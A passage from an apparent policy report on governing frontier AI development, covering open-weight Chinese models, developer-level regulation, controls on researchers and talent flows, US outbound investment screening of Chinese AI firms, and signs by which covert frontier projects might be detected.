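Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so financial records would not show how much the companies relied on their models. Running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. The remaining risks include hidden flaws in the models and dependence on developers who may change their terms. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

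Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to create an "AI bill of materials". They also want an American programme to build open-weight models that companies could use instead. These measures could reduce American dependence on China, but they would not stop a criminal from using the same weights. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that someone breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn with a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran a downloaded copy of the model, DeepSeek could not have cut off access by closing an account.

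### Regulating the developer

A government could also regulate whole companies, not only particular models. The Carnegie Endowment published a proposal for this by Ball and Ramakrishnan in July 2025. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this with banking, where something the bank does can make a safe product risky overnight.

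A spending test avoids several problems with measuring compute. Regulators who set a compute threshold have to decide whether to count the operations used to generate synthetic data, or those repeated after a failed run. If a model keeps learning after release, its training total may never be final. Regulating the company also covers dangers that don't depend on any one model's size, such as a team of small models working together, careless vetting of staff, or poor protection of an algorithmic secret.

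Ball and Ramakrishnan set the threshold of $1 billion a year high to spare start-ups and let regulators concentrate on the largest developers. But some strong developers could fall below it too. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 9 million hours on H100 chips running at 30 per cent of peak speed, which would cost $18 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. On the same assumptions, even a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $190 million. Salaries and failed experiments add a great deal, but an efficient laboratory might still spend less than $1 billion a year. A small company that downloaded an open-weight model and retrained it for hacking would also fall below the threshold.

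California's SB 53 applies only to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model on which they have used or intend to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP. For these companies, yearly revenue above $500 million only adds a duty to publish a safety framework. Lohn defends revenue tests because they limit the burden to companies that can afford security and compliance. But revenue is a poor guide to what a laboratory can afford when it spends investors' money and sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product.

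Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader set of duties in November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation, each of which deals with something a training-compute threshold misses:

| Principle | What a compute threshold misses |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally | Dangers that arise before release |
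| Mandatory testing by the government or licensed testers, with a power to block releases and internal training | Dangerous abilities in models that took little compute |
| Outside evaluators inside the company, with roughly the access of employees | Weak security and safety practices that don't work as described |
| A speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement | The use of finished models to build their successors |
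| Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Progress that comes from better algorithms |

For the last of these, Amodei had earlier considered limiting the compute used for research. He now prefers to block models that reach a given capability without matching safeguards, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). Parekh thinks this, combined with the testing rules, comes close to requiring a licence to train. Such a requirement would need a new law, since the June executive order does not authorise one.

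One possible way to limit the pace of AI progress is to require a waiting period before a much stronger model may help improve later ones. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model before letting it do this research. If a company finished a new model every two months, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of the research for roughly a quarter of that time, and the previous model could continue the work. Two weeks may be enough to catch an obvious fault, but it would not slow progress much.

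Anthropic could afford to comply with these rules more easily than a start-up could, so Amodei has a financial interest in supporting them. But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as also saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that complying with regulation should not protect a company from being sued. Both positions could cost Anthropic money. Liability would also apply to companies too small to be covered by the frontier rules, although a small company could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster.

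## Controlling researchers and engineers

Regulating a company controls its staff only while they work there. To stop people from taking their know-how to competitors or foreign states, governments have refused visas, required companies to get licenses before showing some technology to foreign staff, forbidden citizens to work for certain foreign firms, and stopped people at the border. These measures have changed many careers, but there is little evidence that any of them slowed a rival's AI research, and some drove skilled people to the rival.

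### Few people, and hard to identify

A fairly small group leads the work at a frontier developer. The Hoover Institution found in June 2026 that only 31 of 356 authors had signed all seven of DeepSeek's main papers. Companies pay a lot for such people. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. A good idea can also matter more than extra hardware. Sastry and colleagues point out that the Transformer's inventors had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers. All eight had left Google by 2023, and a year later Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought one of them back.

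A government that wants to restrict the most important people must first identify them, and the usual measures, citation counts and the h-index, are poor guides. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, compared researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers with the 265 authors OpenAI listed for its o1 model. OpenAI's authors averaged about four times as many citations, but DeepSeek's had the higher median h-index, 7 against 6. (A researcher with an h-index of 7 has seven papers with at least seven citations each.) Citations also take time to accumulate. The median citation count for DeepSeek's authors rose from 249 to 681 in little more than a year, partly because other researchers were citing the papers that had made the company famous.

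Governments also have less authority over people than over chips. Visas are the main exception, since foreigners have no general right to enter a country. This is probably why so much policy on AI talent is immigration policy.

### Where leading researchers train and work

Analysts often count researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and treat the country of a researcher's first degree as the country of origin. By this measure, China's share of presenting researchers rose from 29 per cent in 2019 to half in 2025, while the American share fell from 20 to 12 per cent, according to figures from The Economist cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

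Many of the Chinese researchers work in the United States. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that the United States was still the top destination and that people of American or Chinese origin made up 75 per cent of the leading researchers there, up from 58 per cent in 2019. According to CSET, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed American doctorates in AI up to 2018 stayed for at least five years. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed up 100 Chinese researchers from the 2019 NeurIPS sample who were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still doing research at American institutions (The Star, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, 2025).

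Those 100 people were already established in 2019, and younger researchers may choose differently. Sheehan told KrASIA that five or ten years ago, a researcher who wanted to do the best AI work had to come to the United States, but that China now has plenty of opportunities at the frontier. Chinese companies recruit at NeurIPS. Yao Shunyu, a leading OpenAI researcher, left for Tencent. A doctoral student at the University of Texas guessed that 70 per cent of the AI researchers around them stay in the United States and 30 per cent return to China.

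### DeepSeek's workforce

Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers, to trace the careers of DeepSeek's authors, and did so again after the company released V4.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors in the pool | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Affiliated only with Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever affiliated with an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

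American visa rules could not have affected the education of people who never left China. If the United States had refused entry to all 80 authors with American experience, the other 191 could have had the same careers, and many of the 80 might still have become good researchers at home. In the first study, 31 of the 49 authors with American affiliations had spent only one year in the United States.

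DeepSeek's core team is more international than the whole pool, which includes data annotators and business staff. Of the 28 core members with known affiliations in the first study, half had spent part of their careers outside China and eight had been affiliated with American institutions. Visa restrictions might therefore have deprived DeepSeek of some of its most important people, though hardly enough of them to stop the company.

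The career data probably contain some errors. The American affiliations include a children's hospital and several drug companies, which suggests that OpenAlex sometimes merged people who share a name. The study also records DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although published accounts say he studied and worked in China. Such errors would make the authors look more international than they are, so the true share who never left China may be higher. They would also weaken the finding that authors with American experience are the most accomplished, because combining two people's papers in one profile inflates its citation count.

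Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains Chinese researchers who then leave. Their sample can't show how common this is, because they started with people who work for a Chinese company, and naturally most of those who had been abroad had come back. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in the United States and found that most stayed. Both results can be true, but only the second is much help in predicting the effect of admitting a Chinese student.

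### Visas and fees

In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they had ties to institutions that help move civilian technology into China's armed forces. President Biden kept the ban. CSET estimated that the ban could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 science and engineering students a year. Those students could still study in China or in a third country, and China's share of NeurIPS authors continued to rise.

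In September 2025 Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new petition for an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled workers, if the worker was abroad. Officials later explained that the fee generally didn't apply to foreign students already in the country who switched to a work visa, which spared the main route into American AI laboratories. A federal judge upheld the fee that December. A company offering a researcher millions of dollars can pay $100,000, but a university or a small start-up often can't. Less than two weeks after the order, China opened a new K visa for young science and technology graduates, who don't need a job offer to apply.

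Companies also respond to visa limits by moving the work abroad. Britta Glennon, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, found that American multinationals short of H-1B visas hired more people at their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China. When Canada offered work permits to 10,000 H-1B holders in July 2023, applicants filled the quota within two days.

### Limits on sharing technology and on working abroad

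Under the American "deemed export" rule, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, even in conversation, needs the same licence as if it had sent the technology to that person's country. The rule exempts permanent residents and refugees, as well as published information and basic research. The stricter arms-export law works on the same principle. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, under that law, partly for letting Chinese and Iranian graduate students work with technical data from an Air Force drone project. He was sentenced to four years in prison.

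Applied broadly to AI, such a rule would harm American laboratories most, because many of their researchers were born in China. The Commerce Department seems to have recognised this, since it exempted deemed exports from its controls on advanced AI chips. The rule suits a defined set of drawings or source code better than a field where half the team may need to discuss the same experiment.

The October 2022 chip controls also required American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips at Chinese factories. ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers, and American equipment makers pulled engineers out of Yangtze Memory, a Chinese memory-chip manufacturer. The *Wall Street Journal* counted 43 senior executives with American citizenship at 16 listed Chinese chip companies.

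The restrictions caused immediate disruption because chip factories rely on their suppliers' engineers to install and adjust machines. But within a year Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. Some people also gave up their American citizenship to keep their jobs, including Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, whose annual report listed him as a Chinese national in 2025. The Commerce Department had exempted most Americans employed by companies based in the United States or allied countries, so that allied firms would not have to replace their American staff.

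A similar rule for AI might forbid Americans from working for DeepSeek or Moonshot. It would be easier to enforce than a ban on sharing ideas, since employment leaves records. But it would affect few of DeepSeek's authors, most of whom have never worked in the United States and are unlikely to be American citizens.

### Non-compete terms

Employers can use contracts to restrict staff from moving to competitors. Google DeepMind has reportedly used non-compete clauses in Britain that keep some staff from joining a rival for up to a year, while still paying them. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, does not enforce such clauses. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a court in Texas blocked the rule and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

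Michigan provides an unusually good test of the effect of non-compete clauses, because its legislature repealed a ban on them in 1985, apparently by accident. Matt Marx and colleagues found that Michigan inventors then changed employers about 8 per cent less often than inventors in comparable states. They later found that enforcing the clauses also drove inventors, especially those with more influential patents, to states that did not enforce them.

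Because AI secrets lose value quickly, non-competes may protect a company's newest ideas better than a criminal case that takes four years. But a government that encouraged non-competes would stop researchers from leaving an employer they considered reckless, and make it harder for safety-minded staff to start their own company.

### China's exit controls

China has gone furthest in controlling AI researchers. It has long required academics, public employees and executives of state companies to get approval for foreign travel. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 2026) reported that officials had begun to require the same of people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. It was unclear whether officials chose them by seniority or by role.

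The founders of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, had already faced a harsher version. They moved the company from Beijing to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for $2 billion. In March 2026, China's economic planning agency summoned Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The government blocked the sale in April. By September, Manus was independent again under its founding team, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

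Under new border regulations that took effect on 15 September, China can bar citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules and endanger industrial or technological security by doing so. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) adds that people who commit crimes against national security while abroad can face a ban of six months to three years after they return. Later that month, the Taiwanese news site Newtalk relayed a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. The measure was not a blanket ban, and Bloomberg's sources did not know whether it applied to the families of everyone whose travel was restricted.

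The controls stopped Meta from acquiring Manus, but their effect on everyone else will take years to measure. A founder living in Singapore now has a good reason to refuse an invitation to Beijing. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, summarising the same Bloomberg report, notes that ambitious researchers may decide to leave China early in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to restrict. Damien Ma, who directs Carnegie China, told a Singaporean newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent, as quoted in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026).

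### Attracting researchers or denying them

Attracting a researcher from a rival adds one person to your side and removes one from theirs, so the gap changes by two. Refusing the visa leaves the person where they were. The argument for refusal is that some visitors return home with valuable skills. Suppose a share *s* of those admitted stay, and each person who returns has gained skills worth *k* extra researchers to the rival. Admitting them then improves the host's relative position if

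2*s* > (1 − *s*) × *k*.

With 87 per cent staying, *k* would have to exceed 13 for refusal to make sense. If only 70 per cent stayed, the break-even point would fall to just under 5. A few returners may well be worth that much, such as Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then founded Moonshot in China. But the average is what matters here, and a consular officer cannot identify future founders. The calculation also does not include theft, which would justify vetting people for particular sensitive jobs more than excluding students as a class.

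Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, similarly argues that American universities' openness to China has helped the United States more than it has harmed it, because so many strong Chinese researchers stayed. Hostility can reduce that benefit even without a visa ban. Between 2018 and 2022 the Justice Department investigated many academics under the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, and lost or dropped several of the cases. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities near the end of the campaign, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country.

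Qian Xuesen is the classic case of a restriction that backfired. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The American government then kept him from leaving for five years, partly to let his knowledge go out of date. He went to China in 1955 and led its missile programme. This is only one case, but it shows that a skilled person's value to a rival may lie in their ability to learn and teach, which a delay does little to reduce.

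Attracting researchers only helps a government that wants its country to lead in AI. Moving good researchers to the companies with the most chips probably speeds up AI development overall. A government that wants to slow AI development everywhere would need an agreement with other countries, since researchers it discouraged could find work elsewhere.

### Refusal, open letters and whistleblowing

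Researchers can also restrain their own employers. In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, some resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. Sastry and colleagues use this case to argue that talent can be a means of governance even if it is a poor target, and cite a 2019 survey in which many AI researchers said they would probably take part in such protests. But the protest had less effect on the Pentagon, which continued Maven with other contractors. Google also promised after the protest not to build AI weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

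Staff don't always use this power to promote caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which existed partly to put safety ahead of profit, dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, the board backed down, and Altman returned within five days.

In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse Pentagon demands to use AI for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. OpenAI still signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. It soon tightened the wording on surveillance after public and internal criticism, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned over the deal. In their July letter, more than 1,300 AI company employees asked the government to act. Appealing to the government makes sense when the issue is the pace of AI research, because staff who slow down one company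 may simply help its competitors.

Whistleblowers can give a regulator information that counting chips would not reveal, such as a safety test the company ignored. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected frontier developers' employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer on a training team who noticed something alarming might have to rely on general labour law, which mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, and much dangerous conduct in AI is still legal.

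### When fewer people direct the work

As AI systems take over research, keeping skilled people from a rival will matter less, because the rival could run copies of a model instead. A covert project that needed only 30 people to direct its AI systems could also recruit more quietly than one that needed hundreds.

Refusal by employees would also become less effective. Google had to take thousands of signatures seriously because it needed the people who signed to build its products. If AI systems did most of the work, a company would need the consent of far fewer employees and could choose them for their loyalty.

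A small group would be easier to govern through licensing. The United States licenses the individual operators of nuclear reactors, and it could reasonably do the same for a few dozen people with authority over automated AI research. Each would be legally responsible for reporting dangerous results. Licensing the many thousands of people who now work on AI would be much more intrusive and far less useful.

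Those few people would also see more of the project than most employees do today, which would make them better witnesses. But a company could often work out who in a team of 30 had spoken to a regulator, so an anonymous channel would protect them less than it protects one engineer among thousands.

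## Screening investment in AI firms

AI developers pay for researchers and chips largely with investors' money. A government that can't keep engineers from working for a rival might therefore try to cut off some of the rival's funding. Since January 2025, a US rule has banned some American investments in Chinese AI companies and required investors to report others. The rule has probably not slowed those companies much, because most American investors had already left China and Chinese investors have put in far more than the Americans withdrew. In October 2026 the Treasury Department proposed a much broader ban that, unlike the current rule, would not use training compute to decide which AI companies it covers.

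### What an investor brings

Governments can screen both inbound and outbound investment. Inbound screening covers foreign investors who buy into domestic companies, and mainly aims to protect technology those companies already have. In the United States, a committee of several departments, known as CFIUS, does this. S&P Global (2026) found that private equity and venture capital investment from mainland China and Hong Kong into the United States fell from $26.1 billion in 2021 to about $6 billion in 2025. Outbound screening covers domestic investors who buy into foreign companies, and aims to keep those companies from gaining abilities they lack.

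The American government wants to deny certain foreign AI firms the help that comes with American investment, as well as the money. US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the proposed new rule, notes that President Biden's original order of August 2023 was also concerned with the "intangible benefits" of American investment, such as managerial help, prestige, and access to talent, markets and further finance. For example, a well-known venture firm may sit on a start-up's board, introduce it to its first foreign customers and, by investing, reassure other investors.

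But an investor can give some of this help without a deal, by talking with founders, which the rule doesn't restrict. The Information's *Founders Fund, Khosla Ventures Visit China as Country’s AI Prowess Rises* reports that American venture capitalists have sharply cut their investments in Chinese start-ups, but many still spend weeks in the country meeting founders.

### The rule in force since January 2025

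The *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)* (2024), which AGORA reproduces in full, applies to American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under American law, and anyone physically in the United States. An American parent company must also take all reasonable steps to stop foreign companies it controls from making banned investments.

The rule covers investments in companies that do certain work on chips, quantum technology or AI and have their headquarters, registration or main place of business in China, Hong Kong or Macau. A company elsewhere also counts if Chinese people or entities own at least half of it. Covered deals include buying shares, making loans that can convert into shares, and forming joint ventures, but not ordinary bank loans.

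For AI, meeting any one of these tests is enough:

| Test | The investor must report the deal | The investor may not make the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²³ FLOP | More than 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Training compute, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ FLOP | More than 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | The system's design includes such a use | The design is exclusively for such a use, or the company intends it |
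| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots | The company intends such a use | No ban on this ground alone |
| The company is on an American blacklist such as the Entity List | Not applicable | Any work the rule covers is enough |

The United States is therefore using compute to decide where its capital controls apply, and the controls have the same weaknesses as other compute thresholds. The reporting threshold is so low that GPT-3, released in 2020, used three times as much compute. The threshold for a ban is the same as the European Union's threshold for extra duties. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the compute test alone might allow or forbid an investment in DeepSeek depending on whether the rest of the model's training added 3 per cent.

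The lower threshold for biological models has more effect. It would bar American investors from funding a Chinese genome model trained with as much compute as Evo 2, about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Investors can make some deals without permission as long as they report them no later than 30 days after closing. For a violation, the Treasury can impose a civil penalty of up to $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. It can also force the investor to undo a banned deal. AiSeek's *U.S. Treasury proposes expanding high-tech investment restrictions on China* (2026) describes a July 2026 fine of $200,000 against an American company whose subsidiary had invested $92,500 in a Chinese AI and robotics company without reporting it.

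### A minority stake in a Chinese developer

Suppose an American venture fund wants to pay $50 million for 10 per cent of a private Chinese company. The company has trained one model, on text and code, using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The fund must work through these questions:

| Question | Answer in this case | Effect of a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule apply to the fund? | Yes, it is an American entity | A foreign fund outside American control could invest, though an American executive there could not approve a banned deal |
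| Does the company count as Chinese? | Yes, its headquarters are in China | The rule would not apply |
| Does an exception apply? | No, the shares are private | The fund could buy publicly traded shares that carried no special rights |
| Is the company on a blacklist, or does it intend military or surveillance uses? | No | The deal would be illegal |
| Has any of its models taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP? | No, its only model took half that | The deal would be illegal |
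| Did the model learn mainly from biological sequences? | No | The deal would be illegal, since the model exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Did the model take more than 10²³ FLOP? | Yes, 50 times as much | The fund would have to report only if the model met one of the use tests |

The fund can buy the stake but must report it. If it bought the same stake in a company it knew had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the penalty could reach $100 million.

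The fund also has to decide whether to believe the company's figure. It could ask for the number of active parameters and training tokens and apply the usual rule. For example, 40 billion active parameters and 21 trillion tokens give

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (21 × 10¹²) ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The Treasury expects a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", which can include questioning the company, asking for written guarantees and checking public information. Evasive answers count as a warning sign. A fund that does not make such an inquiry can be liable for what it would have discovered. In effect, investors' lawyers have to check a developer's training compute, although they have no independent way to measure it.

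The fund should also ask about the company's next model, because the rule's definition of development includes design and testing. If the company later passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the fund could not buy more private shares, but the rule would not require it to sell shares it had already bought lawfully.

### The proposed ban on all AI investment

In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, part of that year's defence act. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains that the law extended the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, while the Maduro regime lasted, Venezuela. The 2025 rule applies until the Treasury issues new regulations, which are due by 13 March 2027, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment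 Rules*.

The Treasury published its proposal on 22 October 2026, with comments due by 7 December. The proposal would ban investment in a covered company that develops any AI system, which the Treasury now calls a "super intelligence system". Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says the Treasury dropped the compute thresholds because the technology is moving too fast for any single benchmark to identify advanced models. Under the proposal, the fund in the example would no longer need to ask about compute, and its deal would be illegal.

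The ban would cover anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots and autonomous vehicles. It would catch developers that do well with little compute, but also many companies whose products have no obvious military value. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), the Treasury also wants to ban investment in much of biotechnology, including companies that use biological systems to produce medicines.

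The rule may cover small deals too. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, report that it would apply only to deals above $50,000. But Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) says smaller deals are exempt only from the duty to report, and a flat ban leaves little AI investment to report.

Europe has done much less than the United States about outbound investment. In January 2025 the European Commission asked EU member states to review deals their investors had made abroad since 2021 in chips, AI and quantum technology. The request was non-binding and aimed to gather information about the risks. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to match its rules, partly because European companies can still make deals that American ones can't.

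### American money and its replacements

American investors were once important to Chinese AI. CSET counted 2,299 investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, and Americans took part in 401 of them. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37 per cent of the total for all 2,299, though that includes money from non-American investors in the same deals.

The best later figures cover start-ups of every kind. According to Dealroom data reported by China Innovation Watch, Americans supplied more than 20 per cent of Chinese start-up funding in 2017 and 2018 but less than 2 per cent by early 2025. The rule had been in force for only about three months by then, so it can't explain most of the fall. Some investors probably left because they saw the rule coming. Others left for reasons such as Beijing's crackdown on technology companies from 2020 and China's slower growth.

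The rule may matter more now, because Chinese AI has become a much more attractive investment. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026) puts funding at more than 300 billion yuan, or $44.7 billion, in the first six months of 2026. That is more than the total raised in deals with American participation over the seven years CSET studied, though the two counts may define AI companies differently. If Americans had supplied a fifth of the 2026 funding, they would have invested about $9 billion.

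Chinese sources could probably cover a gap of that size. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was seeking at least $12 billion in October, with backing from the technology company Tencent. At the rental price assumed earlier, $12 billion would pay for about 60 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP if DeepSeek could get the chips. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) finds that companies and government-linked investors play a growing role in Chinese AI, while foreign investors play a fairly small one.

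Chinese AI companies have limited funding at home. China Money Network's *China’s AI Sector Faces Funding Challenges Amid Growing Competition* (2026) calls funding a major obstacle, and puts venture funding for American AI companies at more than $380 billion between 2023 and 2026. It also says Chinese state funds tend to favour later-stage companies. An American investment ban might therefore hurt a small, unproven start-up more than DeepSeek, which has been short of chips rather than money. As long as chips remain scarcer than money in China, restricting investment in Chinese developers will add little to the effect of the chip controls.

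### The Manus deals

The case of Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports, shows how hard it can be to decide which country a start-up belongs to. The company behind it, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched the agent in March 2025. A month later Benchmark, a Californian venture firm, led a $75 million investment that reportedly valued the company at about $500 million. The US Treasury then examined the deal.

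Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly concluded that the rule did not apply, because Manus relied on other companies' models and its parent was not registered in China. The first argument was fairly strong, because a company that builds a product on another company's model counts as an AI developer under the rule only if it also does work such as substantially modifying that model. The second was weaker, since coverage also depends on who owns a company and where its managers run it.

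That summer Manus moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Rhodium Group says the move made it hard for the Treasury to justify its review. The 2026 proposal would close both gaps by covering agent software and considering where a company does most of its business.

Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for $2 billion, four times the reported April valuation. The American rule allows such a purchase if the buyer acquires every Chinese-held share and the company no longer counts as Chinese afterwards. This exception makes sense because a complete takeover can bring a team and its technology under American control. Benchmark had invested in Manus before Meta bought it, so American money may have drawn this Chinese team towards the United States.

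The Chinese government objected to Manus moving to Singapore without its approval, a practice known as "Singapore-washing", according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026). After barring the founders from leaving China, the government ordered Meta in April 2026 to reverse its purchase of the company. In August, Tencent and two earlier investors, ZhenFund and HSG (formerly the Chinese arm of the American venture firm Sequoia Capital), were preparing to buy Manus back for roughly what Meta had paid.

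The buyers appear to have got a good price for Manus, which Meta could not keep. 凤凰网's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Manus's annual recurring revenue grew from $100 million when Meta bought it to between $400 million and $500 million by June, partly with help from Meta's advertising system. The price therefore fell from 20 times revenue to four or five times.

Beijing has since tightened its own controls. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes news, reports that officials told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance in late April not to accept American capital without clearance. China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026) describes rules in effect since June that let officials review capital, technology and staff leaving the country. An American investor who finds a gap in the Treasury's rule may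 now still need Beijing's permission, so China's controls can block some investments that the American rule misses.

### What investment screening denies and reveals

Private investments are fairly easy to detect, because they leave a record in contracts, bank transfers and share registers, and their dollar value is as easy to count as chips. But investment screening does badly on concentration and substitution. A Chinese start-up that loses an American investor can turn to Tencent or a state fund, whereas Chinese chipmakers have no substitute for ASML's most advanced machines. The new investor may bring fewer foreign contacts, but nobody has measured how much that slows a developer.

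Americans can also invest legally through the stock market. Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Under the current rule's exception for publicly traded securities, an American fund that could not buy private shares in Zhipu could buy its traded shares. McDermott's *OISP’s publicly traded securities exception, COINS Act* notes that this exception does not cover investments with more than standard minority rights, so an investor can't use it to obtain a board seat. Buying existing shares gives the company no new cash, but a higher share price lets it raise money more cheaply. The proposal would still not cover many stock purchases.

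The Treasury received about 100 reports in the screening rule's first 21 months. Each report must name the foreign company's owners and managers and describe its work and known customers. These details could help officials notice a promising start-up before it rents enough chips to attract attention. The proposed ban would deny Chinese companies somewhat more money, but it would also end most such reports on AI companies, because few private deals would remain legal.

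Neither version reveals much about developers that raise money at home. DeepSeek relied for years on its founder's hedge fund, and a covert state project would have no outside investors to report it. Outbound screening also can't slow AI development everywhere, because American developers can still raise money. They depend heavily on outside capital, so limits on domestic fundraising might slow them considerably, but the COINS Act doesn't impose any.

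## Detecting frontier development from hiring, funding and data purchases

A developer that hides its chips and takes no foreign money must still hire researchers, pay its bills and obtain training data, and people outside the project may notice. An intelligence agency or treaty inspectorate that can't count the chips could use these signs to judge whether a company or state is building a frontier model. Each sign also has ordinary explanations, so the analyst must decide how much suspicion it justifies.

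### Missing papers, in 1942 and now

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to look for foreign responses to his recent discovery about uranium. He found none. American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, as Szilard had urged, and the leading physicists in the field had gone quiet. War work on radar could have explained why some of them had stopped publishing, but hardly why all of them had. Flyorov concluded from their silence that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin.

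Flyorov was right, but Soviet spies had reported on the British bomb project the previous autumn, so his letter mainly supported what Moscow could already have concluded.

An analyst would learn less about AI from missing papers. OpenAI published the details of GPT-3 in 2020 and Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022, but *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* treats such openness as a norm that companies need to re-establish. American laboratories now routinely leave their methods unpublished, so a halt in publication would be stronger evidence if it came from DeepSeek, which still publishes its methods. Even then, a Chinese researcher who stops attending conferences may simply lack permission to travel.

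The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already searches scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests doing the same for AI. This would work best against people who make little effort to hide, such as researchers who defy a ban on principle and publish their results.

### Signals over the life of a project

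The timings below are rough. Construction may be the first visible sign of a project that builds its own data centre, but there is no construction to detect if the project rents chips.

| Signal | Who can see it | When it appears | Innocent activity that looks the same |
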